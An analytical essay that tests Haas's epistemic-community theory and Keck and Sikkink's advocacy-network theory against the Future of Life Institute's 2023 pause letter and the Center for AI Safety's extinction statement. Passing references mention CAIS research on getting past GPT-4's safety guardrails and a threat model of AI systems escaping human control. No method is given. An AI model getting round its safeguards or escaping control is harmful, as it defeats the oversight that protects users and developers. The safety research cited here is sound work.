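# Epistemic communities, advocacy networks and functional actors as models of AI risk organizations

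## The organizations, their 2023 statements and the question of influence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) are American nonprofits that work to reduce the chance of artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. In 2023 each published a short text about the danger and gathered signatures for it. In its pause letter, published in March, FLI asked AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. In May CAIS published the extinction statement, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of the year governments had held a summit on AI safety in Britain, and both organizations believed they had helped to change officials' minds. International relations, the academic study of how states deal with one another and with outside groups,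 has several theories of how such groups might influence officials, but none was developed with AI in mind.

### Two small organizations

FLI is the older of the two. Five board members founded it in May 2014 and launched it with an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to FLI's *Our history*. They were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president in 2023; Anthony Aguirre, its executive director that year; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Victoria Krakovna; and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers ran it at first, with Krakovna coordinating them, according to FLI's *About us*.

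FLI has never worked only on AI. In 2015 it brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to discuss safety, and started what it describes as the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme in the field. A second conference in 2017 produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early list of guidelines for governing the technology. In the same year FLI gathered support from 3,700 scientists for the United Nations treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, and released *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons, which by its count has had more than 100 million views. FLI therefore had almost a decade of experience with open letters, conferences and publicity when it published the pause letter.

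The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists spending of $16.3 million and 21 staff, not counting the board. About three-fifths of the money went to grantmaking and $2.2 million to policy research and advocacy. According to FLI's *Finances* page, its main backers have been Elon Musk, who paid for the early grant programme; the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin, by far the largest donor; and Tallinn.

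Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in San Francisco in 2022, after Hendrycks had finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. When TIME profiled Hendrycks in 2023, CAIS had "more than a dozen employees". Its largest known backer at that point was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization whose *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records its support for 2022. FLI also gave CAIS a small grant. Hendrycks also became safety adviser to xAI, which Musk launched in July 2023, for a salary of one dollar a year and no equity.

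The Center for AI Safety's *About us* divides the organization's work into research, field-building (drawing people into AI safety and equipping them) and advocacy. CAIS does a good deal of research itself. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), its researchers' work that year included a method for getting past the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other chatbots, and a benchmark of ethical behavior in AI agents. CAIS also ran a computing cluster that about 200 outside researchers were using for 63 projects by November, and it hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. FLI has a safety strategist and several policy researchers on its staff, but it mostly pays others to do technical research. The difference matters for any theory that rests on expertise, because CAIS can speak about AI systems partly from its own experiments, while FLI mostly has to rely on the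 authority of scientists who sign its letters.

### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter's central request is that every AI laboratory immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers could not arrange a pause quickly. The letter does not define "more powerful". FLI later suggested in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation in a training run could serve as the measure.

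The letter also asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit. FLI also wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, a system of auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The letter warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and job losses to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it did not use the word "extinction". Its footnotes cited both papers on the present social harms of language models and books on superintelligence.

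FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing); Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. By 31 March the signatories included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, by FLI's count. The best known included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Gary Marcus.

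The final number of signatures is slightly uncertain, since FLI's annual report lists over 33,000 and a later copy of the letter's page shows 31,810. The difference matters little, but the list needs some care as evidence of opinion. The letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and some people maliciously added other people's names, after which FLI tightened its checks. FLI also acknowledged that not all the genuine signatories agreed with every part of the text.

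Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, whose agreement the pause most needed, did not sign the letter and rejected the idea of a voluntary pause, as the news channel Cheddar reported two months later.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It holds that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a worldwide priority, on a level with other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no measures, no deadline and no mention of who should act. The statement was deliberately short, as David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree to it. In the accompanying text, CAIS explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that each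 should be able to see how many others shared the concern.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed on the day of release, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The number later rose to about 600, a fiftieth of the pause letter's total, but the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wanted eminent signatories and confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three Turing Award winners (Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the cryptographer Martin Hellman), writers of leading textbooks, professors at Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. A few politicians also signed, including the US congressman Ted Lieu and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

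Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies, also signed the statement. Executives from Microsoft signed too, but Meta's leaders did not. CAIS lists Hassabis and Amodei, who came to their companies from research, under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". Anyone who wants to treat the statement as the view of scientists has to decide how to count signatories who are experts on the technology but also sell it.

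Bengio, Russell and Tallinn, among others, signed both texts, and Tegmark also signed the CAIS statement. The lists differ mainly in their company heads. Whatever the executives' motives, signing in March meant agreeing to halt their company's main project, whereas the May statement committed its signatories to no particular action. Agreement that the danger is serious was therefore much wider in 2023 than agreement on what to do about it.

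### Why influence is hard to establish

Both organizations have published their own assessments of what they achieved. In a review at the end of 2023, CAIS wrote that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK". As evidence, it noted that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, replied that the government was looking at the matter very carefully, that the White House press secretary answered a question about the statement, and that the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in a speech. These responses are good evidence that the statement received attention, but much weaker evidence that it influenced policy, because a government can consider something carefully and then do nothing, or do what its officials had already planned. CAIS also depends on donations, and its review ends with an appeal for them, so it has an obvious reason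 to judge its own influence favorably.

FLI claims an influence closer to policy. Before the British summit it recommended that governments meet again every six months, and in its annual report it counts the later summits in South Korea and France as a recommendation that governments followed. FLI may be right, but the order of events is also consistent with its having made no difference. A host who wants a summit to matter will probably plan a second one without outside advice, and other groups may have proposed the same thing.

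It is especially hard to tell whether the 2023 statements influenced policy, for two reasons. First, GPT-4 provoked the pause letter, but ministers could also see directly from GPT-4 what the new systems could do. If the same event prompts a petition and a policy, one will follow the other even if neither has any effect on the other. Second, several governments were already working on AI regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, the same day Britain published its approach to AI regulation, and the European Union's lawmakers had by then been negotiating a broad AI law for some time.

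The European case also shows that one can underestimate a group's influence by ignoring what it did before its most famous act. FLI had published an open letter to the European Commission in June 2020, asking it to consider future AI capabilities in its rules, and Tegmark testified in the European Parliament in March 2022 on general-purpose AI systems. If FLI influenced the European law, some of that influence may predate the pause letter and have had little to do with mass signatures.

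Neither the disappointment of signatories nor the satisfaction of organizers is a reliable measure of the letter's influence. Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published a collection of signatories' comments, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which Marcus complained of much talk, many photo opportunities and no new laws. The institute's own summary on the same page was more positive, citing a stronger draft law in Europe, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Frazier (2024), a law professor, judged in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the call for a moratorium had done nothing to slow AI's momentum, but also took the section on AI risks in a US Senate group's policy roadmap as a sign of the same community's political influence. These two judgments are compatible because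 slowing down AI companies and changing what senators write are different outcomes, and people who argue about whether the letters "worked" often have different outcomes in mind.

From here on, influence means a change in what a government says, sets up or requires that would probably not have happened without the group. For example, a government might sign a summit declaration, set up a public institute that tests AI models, or pass a law that obliges developers to report accidents. Newspaper coverage, signatures, opinion polls and promises by companies do not count in themselves, though any of them may contribute to such a change.

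A group has influence if it changes the timing or wording of a government's response, for example if the government would otherwise have acted two years later or in vaguer terms. Influence does not require success, so FLI could have failed completely to get its pause and still have influenced governments, perhaps even in directions it disliked.

The word "probably" makes the definition hard to apply, because nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without the letters. Some kinds of evidence are still stronger than others. An official's testimony that a group's proposal changed a decision is strong evidence of influence, and so is a draft that shows the change being made. Distinctive wording that passes from a group's paper into a government's is weaker evidence. The timing of a policy that follows a letter is very weak evidence unless the other likely causes look weak.

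### Three accounts of influence

The political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of validity and a policy project. He wanted to know how governments work out what they want when a problem is too technical for them, and he argued that a large part of the answer was the influence of the experts officials consult.

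Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, also political scientists, describe a transnational advocacy network as a set of actors who work internationally on an issue, share values and a way of talking about it, and exchange a great deal of information with one another. They asked how people with little formal power get states to change their conduct.

In the Copenhagen School of security studies, a functional actor is one that significantly influences security decisions but is neither the thing under threat nor the one who declares the threat. The category comes from research on securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as an existential threat that justifies emergency measures.

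These accounts call for different evidence, even about the same document, such as the extinction statement. A researcher following Haas would ask whether the signatories are experts on the specific claim and whether they believe it for shared reasons that they could test. For Keck and Sikkink, the list of signatories gives a campaign credibility, and the comparison with nuclear war makes a strange danger familiar. A scholar of the Copenhagen School would ask which governments went on to declare a threat to humanity's survival and what exceptional measures they took.

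Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in a passage that Frazier quotes, already call the people who work on AI safety an epistemic community. They argue that the community's spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organizations ensures that it will continue to take part in the debate about AI. This prediction is testable, and it leads to the two questions that the rest of the inquiry has to answer: which of the three accounts best explains what FLI and CAIS achieved in 2023, and what does each imply about how long such influence lasts?

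## The epistemic community account: influence through recognized expertise

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argued that experts can shape what a government takes its interests to be when its officials are unsure which policy would serve the country. Many other theories of international relations assume that governments already know what they want. But a minister who has to decide about an invisible layer of ozone, or about nuclear missiles that nobody has ever fired in war, may be unable to tell which policy is best for the country. If FLI and CAIS gained their influence as experts in this way, they owe it much more to what they and their best-known signatories understood about AI than to the number of people who signed.

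### What the members share

For Haas, the experts in an epistemic community may come from several disciplines, but others must accept their authority on a subject that matters for policy. The special issue's case of the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer illustrates the four features that members share.

Members of an epistemic community share principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act together. The ozone scientists, for example, believed that the ozone layer was worth protecting. Members also share causal beliefs, drawn from their own analysis of the problem, about what results possible policies would have. The ozone scientists reasoned that certain industrial gases destroy ozone, so controls on those gases would protect the layer. Members share notions of validity, or standards for deciding which findings to trust. Finally, they share a policy enterprise, a set of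 practices they direct at the problem because they think this will make people better off.

The standards of validity are internal to the group. Haas doubted that outsiders could usually apply them, and he treated knowledge as accepted belief, correct or not. A group could therefore meet the whole definition and change a government's policy while being wrong. Researchers can ask whether CAIS influenced governments as an epistemic community without first settling whether AI could cause human extinction. They need to examine whether the experts accepted that claim by standards they shared.

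Haas also expected such communities to be fairly small, so the plausible candidates are the few dozen researchers and organizers at the center of both texts rather than the 30,000 or so people who signed the pause letter.

### Uncertainty, interpretation, institutionalization

Haas uses these three words to summarize how experts gain influence. Uncertainty arises when a state's success depends heavily on what other states do, or when an action has many consequences that officials can only partly estimate. Officials then need someone to explain how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they interfered with it, rather than just raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions.

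Experts meet that need by interpreting the problem for officials. Officials cannot easily check the interpretation, so it affects which options look sensible to them. The experts' influence becomes institutionalized if members of the community take up posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. Their view of the problem then becomes part of routine work and can outlast the alarm that first brought them in.

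Officials do not always notice how little they understand, and they often look for help only after a crisis or shock. In normal times they can rely on political calculation and their agency's standard procedures. After a shock, leaders may not know who their allies are or which position will keep them in power, and the standard procedures may stop working. Experts can also cause the shock. A scientific advance or a report that reaches the news can alarm the public and officials at the same time, which puts officials under pressure to act.

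The special issue drew on two schools of thought about when leaders accept expert advice. Organization theory holds that leaders defer to whoever can offer credible technical advice, while scholars of politics expect them to accept only advice that serves goals they already have. Haas allowed for both, and added that experts consulted for political reasons may still move policy toward goals the leader never had in mind.

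He listed four services that experts can provide:

- They explain cause and effect, including the likely results of each course of action and sometimes who would gain and lose.
- They show how the problem is linked to others, since a solution in one area can do damage in another.
- They help a state, or a faction within it, to define its interests, which may change once it understands how the problem arises.
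- They help to formulate policy, sometimes by working out the details of a decision that leaders have already made and sometimes by proposing the alternatives.

Experts' power to propose alternatives is greater than it sounds, because ruling out an option as unworkable narrows the choice before the minister makes it. Officials may also use experts in less admirable ways, citing an estimate of the danger to justify waiting or, when a policy goes wrong, pointing to the advice they received.

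### How to tell experts from campaigners

Many groups advise governments, and Haas used a figure made of two small grids to distinguish epistemic communities from the rest. The grids can be combined as follows.

| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Consensual | Shared |
| Interest groups and social movements | Shared | Unshared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
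| Disciplines and professions | Unshared | Shared | Consensual | Unshared |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | Unshared | Unshared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | Unshared | Unshared | Disputed or absent | Unshared |

"Interests" here means a common policy enterprise, and consensual knowledge is what the relevant experts accept by their own tests. Members of a social movement share goals but need not agree on how the world works. People can campaign together against whaling even if some think whales are dying out and others object to the killing however many whales there are. The special issue's study of whaling therefore treats the scientists who study whales, the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists as three different kinds of group.

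A profession, by contrast, shares methods but not a cause. Haas gave the example of economists, who as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians, who apply a particular theory to particular policies, may form an epistemic community. By the same reasoning, AI researchers in general are not an epistemic community, but those who think that advanced AI could escape human control, and who work to prevent it, might be.

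Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by their conduct, which is easier to observe than their beliefs. If members of an epistemic community encountered anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, they would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would not. Dunlop's handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities* (2011) quotes an earlier book in which Haas expected experts to "retract their advice or suspend judgement" in that situation. In Dunlop's reading, causal beliefs and notions of validity are the two essential features of an epistemic community. If members cannot settle a serious challenge by their own standards, they no longer have authoritative advice to give.

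The withdrawal test is a good one in principle, and some cases come close to it. For instance, atmospheric scientists who worked for companies stood by their findings about ozone even though these conflicted with their employers' immediate economic needs. But an observer can apply the test only after an anomaly has appeared, and a warning about a future catastrophe may not produce a clear one for decades. People who expect a disaster later and people who expect none would both predict that none has happened so far.

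### The precedent of nuclear arms control

Nobody has observed an AI system causing human extinction, so one may doubt that anybody can be an expert on it. Nuclear strategists had a similar problem but still became very influential. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), also in the special issue, traces how a group of American scientists and strategists developed the idea of nuclear arms control. Since there had been no nuclear war, leaders' expectations of one depended on theories, abstract propositions and models, which this group supplied.

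The members came from different fields and institutions. Economists such as Thomas Schelling applied game theory to the confrontation between the superpowers. At the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US military, Albert Wohlstetter studied how vulnerable bombers and missiles were to a surprise attack. Many of the physicists had worked in the wartime weapons laboratories, and several joined the President's Science Advisory Committee. The electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner, who also sat on that committee, recalled that a government study had convinced him that protecting the American people in a global nuclear war was not feasible.

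The group's central idea was that neither side would have a reason to strike first as long as both could be sure of striking back. One odd consequence was that missile defenses could make everyone less safe, because they threatened the other side's ability to retaliate. Most senior officers found such theories strange, since they seemed to imply that American forces should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces. The American government nevertheless based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on these ideas. The ideas spread to Soviet experts and officials, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited defenses against ballistic missiles. Adler compares the process to evolution because experts produce ideas, governments select some of them, and the selected ideas spread.

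Adler also found that the community consisted of several factions, which had common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. Some of those rivals thought that a nuclear war could be fought and won. Others wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, although scientists who favored disarmament sometimes supported arms control as a temporary measure. An epistemic community can thus be much less united than Haas's definition suggests.

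This finding helps the case for AI risk organizations, whose supporters include people who fear that criminals or states will misuse AI and people who fear that AI systems will escape control. They could count as factions of one community. But the arms controllers' factions shared a theory of what made war more or less likely, and nobody doubted that the weapons could destroy cities, whereas in 2023 even the existence of the danger from AI was in dispute. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website of the movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, recommended Adler's article and likened its scientists and strategists to that movement. The comparison is better evidence of the movement's hopes than of its achievements.

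### Cohesion, and experts who are not scientists

Twenty years after the special issue, the political scientist Mai'a Davis Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that scholars had mostly asked whether an epistemic community existed and seldom how strong it was. She proposed that a community persuades outsiders better if it is internally cohesive, and that cohesion comes largely from professionalism. She suggested measuring it by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. None of the four has a required minimum, so a community can be weak on one and strong on the others.

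One of her examples illustrates how strong cohesion can be. When European Union governments give their senior military representatives firm instructions that clash with an existing consensus, the representatives often stay away and send deputies to read the instructions out.

Cross also disagrees with Haas about uncertainty. She regards it as nearly constant in world politics, so experts may be at work all the time, not only after a crisis. Experts may need to establish themselves before a crisis to be heard during one. That fits FLI, which spent years bringing AI researchers together in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar before ChatGPT existed.

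Cross also revises the account of who can belong. Haas had written that members need not be natural scientists, but later researchers mostly studied scientists. Cross argues that diplomats, judges, bankers and military officers can have just as strong a claim to authoritative knowledge. This makes room for the philosophers and policy analysts at FLI and CAIS, but it also makes the concept easier to satisfy, which may make it less useful as an explanation. Cross still strictly requires that the policy goals come from the members' expert knowledge, because otherwise the members lose their authority with officials.

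People who work on AI risk are probably highly cohesive by her measures of meetings and common culture, but less so by her measure of training, since the field has no standard qualification. The link she draws between cohesion and influence is still a hypothesis. Members of a close-knit group may take the same position because they have weighed the same evidence, or because they shared the same values before looking at any, and officials may find it hard to tell which.

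### The case for AI risk organizations

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was the kind of shock Haas described. Within months, ministers faced a technology that few of their officials understood and that its developers could not fully explain. The measures one country could safely take depended on what others did, and nobody could confidently estimate the consequences of acting or waiting.

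The experts who came forward were among the most recognized in their field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. In early May 2023, Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and news outlets around the world reported it. Four weeks later, CAIS published the extinction statement with Hinton's and Bengio's names at the top. Through this news coverage, experts created shocks in addition to the one OpenAI had created with ChatGPT.

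All four of Haas's services appear in what the two organizations and their allies did that year. Bengio explained to a US Senate subcommittee in July how AI could get out of control. By comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, CAIS linked it to problems that governments already had ministries and treaties for. If no country can be sure of controlling the most advanced systems, rivals share an interest in restraint that they may not have recognized before. FLI's pause letter listed policies, from audits to the tracking of computing power. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe much the same sequence, in which existential risk became a regular topic in the news and policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to this community for solutions.

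China provides some of the most interesting evidence, because an American nonprofit has no voters or donors to mobilize there. Concern about AI safety in China began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the inclusion of prominent Chinese AI figures in the extinction statement and at Britain's summit legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority, although economic growth still came first. A group of Chinese policy specialists with international connections later created the China AI Safety and Development Association, which could take part in global discussions. Haas expected ideas to spread this way, from experts in one country to experts in another and then to their government. The evidence does not isolate CAIS's contribution, because Carnegie credits the statement and the summit together, and it does not show that AI safety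 moved from a potential priority to actual policy.

Critics of the theory would read the same events differently. Ronald Krebs, whose objections Cross discusses, thinks that leaders take experts' advice on technical details but rarely on the basic questions of international politics. James Sebenius argued in the special issue itself that experts have to bargain like everyone else and their influence may depend on turning a natural coalition of believers into a winning one. The list of signatories to the extinction statement looks much like coalition-building. The heads of three AI companies gave the statement weight that more professors could not have, and only part of that weight came from expertise.

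In her summary of later research, Cross notes that epistemic communities tend to persuade early in a debate, on new and complex issues, and where respected quantitative data exist. AI risk in 2023 clearly met the conditions of timing and novelty, but experts had few such data on how existing systems might lead to extinction.

### CAIS measured against the four features

Writers often call the people who work on AI safety an epistemic community without applying Haas's definition. Frazier, for example, quotes the phrase but does not use Haas's criteria. He thinks that nobody can define the AI safety community precisely, and compares it to a lump of play-doh that takes the shape of whoever held it last. In his account, shared concerns unite its members, which would place them closer to a social movement in Haas's table. This loose use of the term is common. Dunlop found 638 works that cited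 Haas's essay, but very few of them identified a community by the four features in Haas's definition.

Haas's definition applies to networks, so a single small organization like CAIS could at most be part of an epistemic community. Applying the definition also gives different results for CAIS's own researchers and for the people who signed its statement.

Both groups clearly share principled beliefs. The extinction statement expresses one. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so the statement is distinctive for the priority it gives to the risk from AI.

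**Causal beliefs.** The statement gives no account of how AI would cause extinction, but in June 2023 Dan Hendrycks and two CAIS colleagues published an overview of four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, races between developers, accidents in organizations, and AI systems that escape control. CAIS's staff probably agree on most of this. The signatories may not, since someone who worries only about AI-designed viruses could sign alongside someone who worries only about loss of control.

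CAIS is weakest on shared notions of validity. Its technical work follows the ordinary standards of machine learning. When its researchers found a way past the safety guardrails of GPT-4, for example, others could repeat the experiment. That experiment shows that developers cannot yet make a chatbot refuse reliably, but not that a much more capable system would seek or gain power over people, and researchers had no agreed test for that further claim. Haas asked only for standards that the members accept among themselves, so a small circle could still qualify if its members agreed on which arguments to trust. Surveys can measure how far the wider field agreed with the conclusion, but wide agreement would not prove that people had reached it by common standards.

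CAIS's staff share a common policy enterprise, since they combine research, training and advocacy around a single problem. The signatories, however, did not commit to any measure, which made such a broad list possible.

CAIS's researchers come fairly close to meeting Haas's definition, though there is real doubt about whether they share consensual knowledge. The signatories as a group do not meet it. FLI fits the definition less well than CAIS because it did less research of its own and its pause letter combined very different accounts of how AI could cause harm, from propaganda to superintelligence. Both organizations could still convey an epistemic community's views to governments without being one.

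The withdrawal test adds little for 2023, because no anomaly made researchers choose whether to withdraw. Hinton had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least thirty to fifty years away, and he said in 2023 that he no longer thought so, but that change of mind brought him into the policy debate. A harder case would be a researcher who concluded that the danger was small and gave up a platform, or an organization that told its donors it was no longer needed.

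### Kalish on the United States and China

Kalish (2025) applies the theory to the AI safety movement in *Existential Risk*, a government thesis at the College of William & Mary. He asks why a transnational coalition of researchers, scientists and advocates failed to achieve lasting influence on policy, and compares the United States and China from 2015 to 2024. He concludes that the movement had acquired many of the attributes of an epistemic community, but that competition between the great powers limited what it could do.

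Kalish argues that the Biden administration was receptive to safety regulation at first, but that political fragmentation, pressure for deregulation and a renewed interest in deploying AI for strategic advantage then pushed it aside. In China, the state supported principles of AI ethics and gave experts a role in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first. More generally, he claims that states can sideline even a robust expert community if its agenda conflicts with their ideas of power and technological dominance.

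The argument is plausible, and it agrees with Haas, who wrote that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far they follow expert networks. But Kalish chose the two countries that were competing hardest with each other. Without a country outside that race for comparison, it is hard to know whether competition sidelined the experts or they lacked the consensual knowledge that would have made them hard to ignore. Adler's arms controllers are also hard for Kalish to explain, because they succeeded in the middle of the Cold War, so rivalry between great powers cannot be enough by itself to shut experts out. The arms controllers offered each government a way to make the rivalry less dangerous without giving up its deterrent. A government that believes it is in a race for AI may find it much harder to see what it would keep if it slowed down.

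## The advocacy network account: influence through values, framing and pressure

Specialists learned little about AI from the pause letter or the extinction statement. If the two texts changed what governments did, the reason may be who signed them, what they compared AI to and how widely newspapers reported them. Keck and Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (Cornell University Press, 1998) explains this kind of influence. Its cases include campaigns for human rights in Latin America, for tropical forests and against violence toward women, as well as the much older movements against slavery and for women's suffrage.

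### Who belongs to an advocacy network

Shared values, a common discourse and dense exchanges of information and services hold an advocacy network together. Keck and Sikkink distinguish these networks by motive from two other kinds of cross-border network. Companies and banks cooperate mainly for profit, and scientists in an epistemic community cooperate mainly because they share causal beliefs. Members of an advocacy network are motivated by principled beliefs. Like members of a social movement in Haas's table, they need not agree on what causes the harm they oppose.

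The advocacy network account fits the signatories of the 2023 texts much better than Haas's definition of an epistemic community does. That spring, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". They shared a belief that AI development was going too fast. Some wanted to reach regulators or the public, and others hoped to help cautious developers justify their caution. The sample is small, and people with reservations may have been especially keen to explain their signatures.

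Campaigners often sign a text for the attention it will attract, so none of this is evidence against an advocacy network. But a feeling that companies are moving too fast is a weak shared value, and most signatories probably exchanged little with one another. They seem better described as supporters recruited by a much smaller network.

Keck and Sikkink list seven kinds of possible member: research and advocacy organizations, both international and domestic; local social movements; foundations; the media; churches, trade unions, consumer organizations and intellectuals; parts of regional and international organizations; and parts of the executive or legislature of governments. A network need not contain all of them. Foundations are on the list, so grant funding does not disqualify FLI and CAIS. Officials are also on the list, and the signatories CAIS published include a US congressman, Taiwan's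 digital minister Audrey Tang, and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament affairs at the United Nations. Churches, unions and local movements had little visible part in either text.

The list does not include companies, so the AI executives who signed the extinction statement are hard to place. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* that businesses, consultancies and private law firms have since become more active in advocacy. But a law firm that helps refugees for free is supporting a campaign to change other people's conduct, whereas OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were building the systems that CAIS was warning about.

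### Four tactics

**Information politics** means getting usable facts quickly and credibly to where they will have the most effect. After Argentina's armed forces seized power in 1976, they secretly abducted and killed thousands of people. Relatives and survivors passed names and testimony to organizations abroad, and Amnesty International sent a mission to Argentina and published its findings. Such material has to be accurate, because a government will use any mistake to discredit the rest, and vivid enough to make distant readers care.

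**Symbolic politics** is the use of symbols, actions or stories to make sense of a situation for people far away from it. For example, the mothers of Argentina's disappeared wore white headscarves as they walked around the Plaza de Mayo in Buenos Aires.

**Leverage politics** means calling on powerful actors where the weaker members of a network would have no influence. Material leverage uses money, arms, trade or votes, while moral leverage shames the target. The United States used material leverage on Argentina when it cut off military aid, and in 1978 the junta agreed to let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visit in return for American export credits. Campaigners against Nestlé used both types. In 1977 American activists began a boycott over the company's marketing of infant formula in poor countries, where many mothers had only unsafe water to mix it with. The World Health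 Organization adopted a marketing code in 1981, and the organizers ended the boycott in 1984, after Nestlé agreed to follow the code.

**Accountability politics** is the effort to hold powerful actors to what they have already said. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords in 1975 largely because they recognized Europe's postwar borders, but the accords also contained promises on human rights. Dissidents in Moscow set up a group to record violations of those promises, and sympathizers in the West took up its reports.

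### The boomerang, and when campaigns succeed

The best-known idea in the book is the boomerang pattern, a route by which people with no influence over their own government can reach it from outside:

1. Activists try to change their government's conduct and find the way blocked, through repression or because officials ignore them.
2. They bypass the government and take their information to allies abroad.
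3. The allies press their own governments, or an international organization, to act.
4. Those governments or organizations put pressure on the government that the activists could not move.

Campaigns against Latin American dictatorships in the 1970s and 1980s followed versions of this path, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Multiple boomerangs*. Democracies can also block activists. Sikkink (2005), in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, describes how an amnesty law kept Chileans from seeking justice at home for the crimes of Augusto Pinochet's military government, even after the return to democracy. They brought a case in a Spanish court instead, which led to Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998. Pinochet eventually went home, but Chile's Supreme Court had meanwhile ruled that past disappearances were continuing crimes that the amnesty did not cover.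 Victims could then reopen hundreds of cases.

Keck and Sikkink expect networks to form where domestic channels are blocked, where activists believe that working together will help, and where conferences and other contacts let them meet. They describe five stages of influence, from putting an issue on the agenda to changing what states do. Whether a network succeeds in moving through them depends on the issue, the network and the target.

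Campaigns work best on two types of issue: bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially if a short and clear causal chain shows who is responsible, and the denial of legal equality. Campaigners may have to establish that chain themselves. Nestlé could blame babies' deaths on dirty water and poverty, so campaigners had to persuade people that the company's marketing of infant formula came earlier in the chain and that the company could stop it.

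The network should be dense, with many members, strong connections and reliable information, and it should include people from the country it wants to change. Without local members, the target can dismiss the campaign as foreign interference. The target also has to be vulnerable, either because outsiders control something it wants or because it cares about the gap between its promises and its conduct.

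### The two texts as campaign documents

By these standards, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and FLI were capable campaigners, and they were probably most skillful in their use of symbols. CAIS conveyed the seriousness of the danger by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. It headed its press release with the claim that the risk of extinction from AI was "on Scale with Nuclear War" and quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks called for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. FLI used its pause letter to make the point that governments and scientists had stopped dangerous work before. Its examples of technologies on which society had already "hit pause" were human cloning, inherited changes to human genes, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and eugenics.

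The extinction statement is deliberately short and contains no technical terms, although CAIS's own researchers could have supplied plenty. CAIS announced it on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, in a post titled *Statement on AI Extinction*. CAIS hoped the statement would bring extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of views people can voice without seeming extreme. This goal fits Keck and Sikkink's account, since activists often have to make an issue discussable before they can win anything on it.

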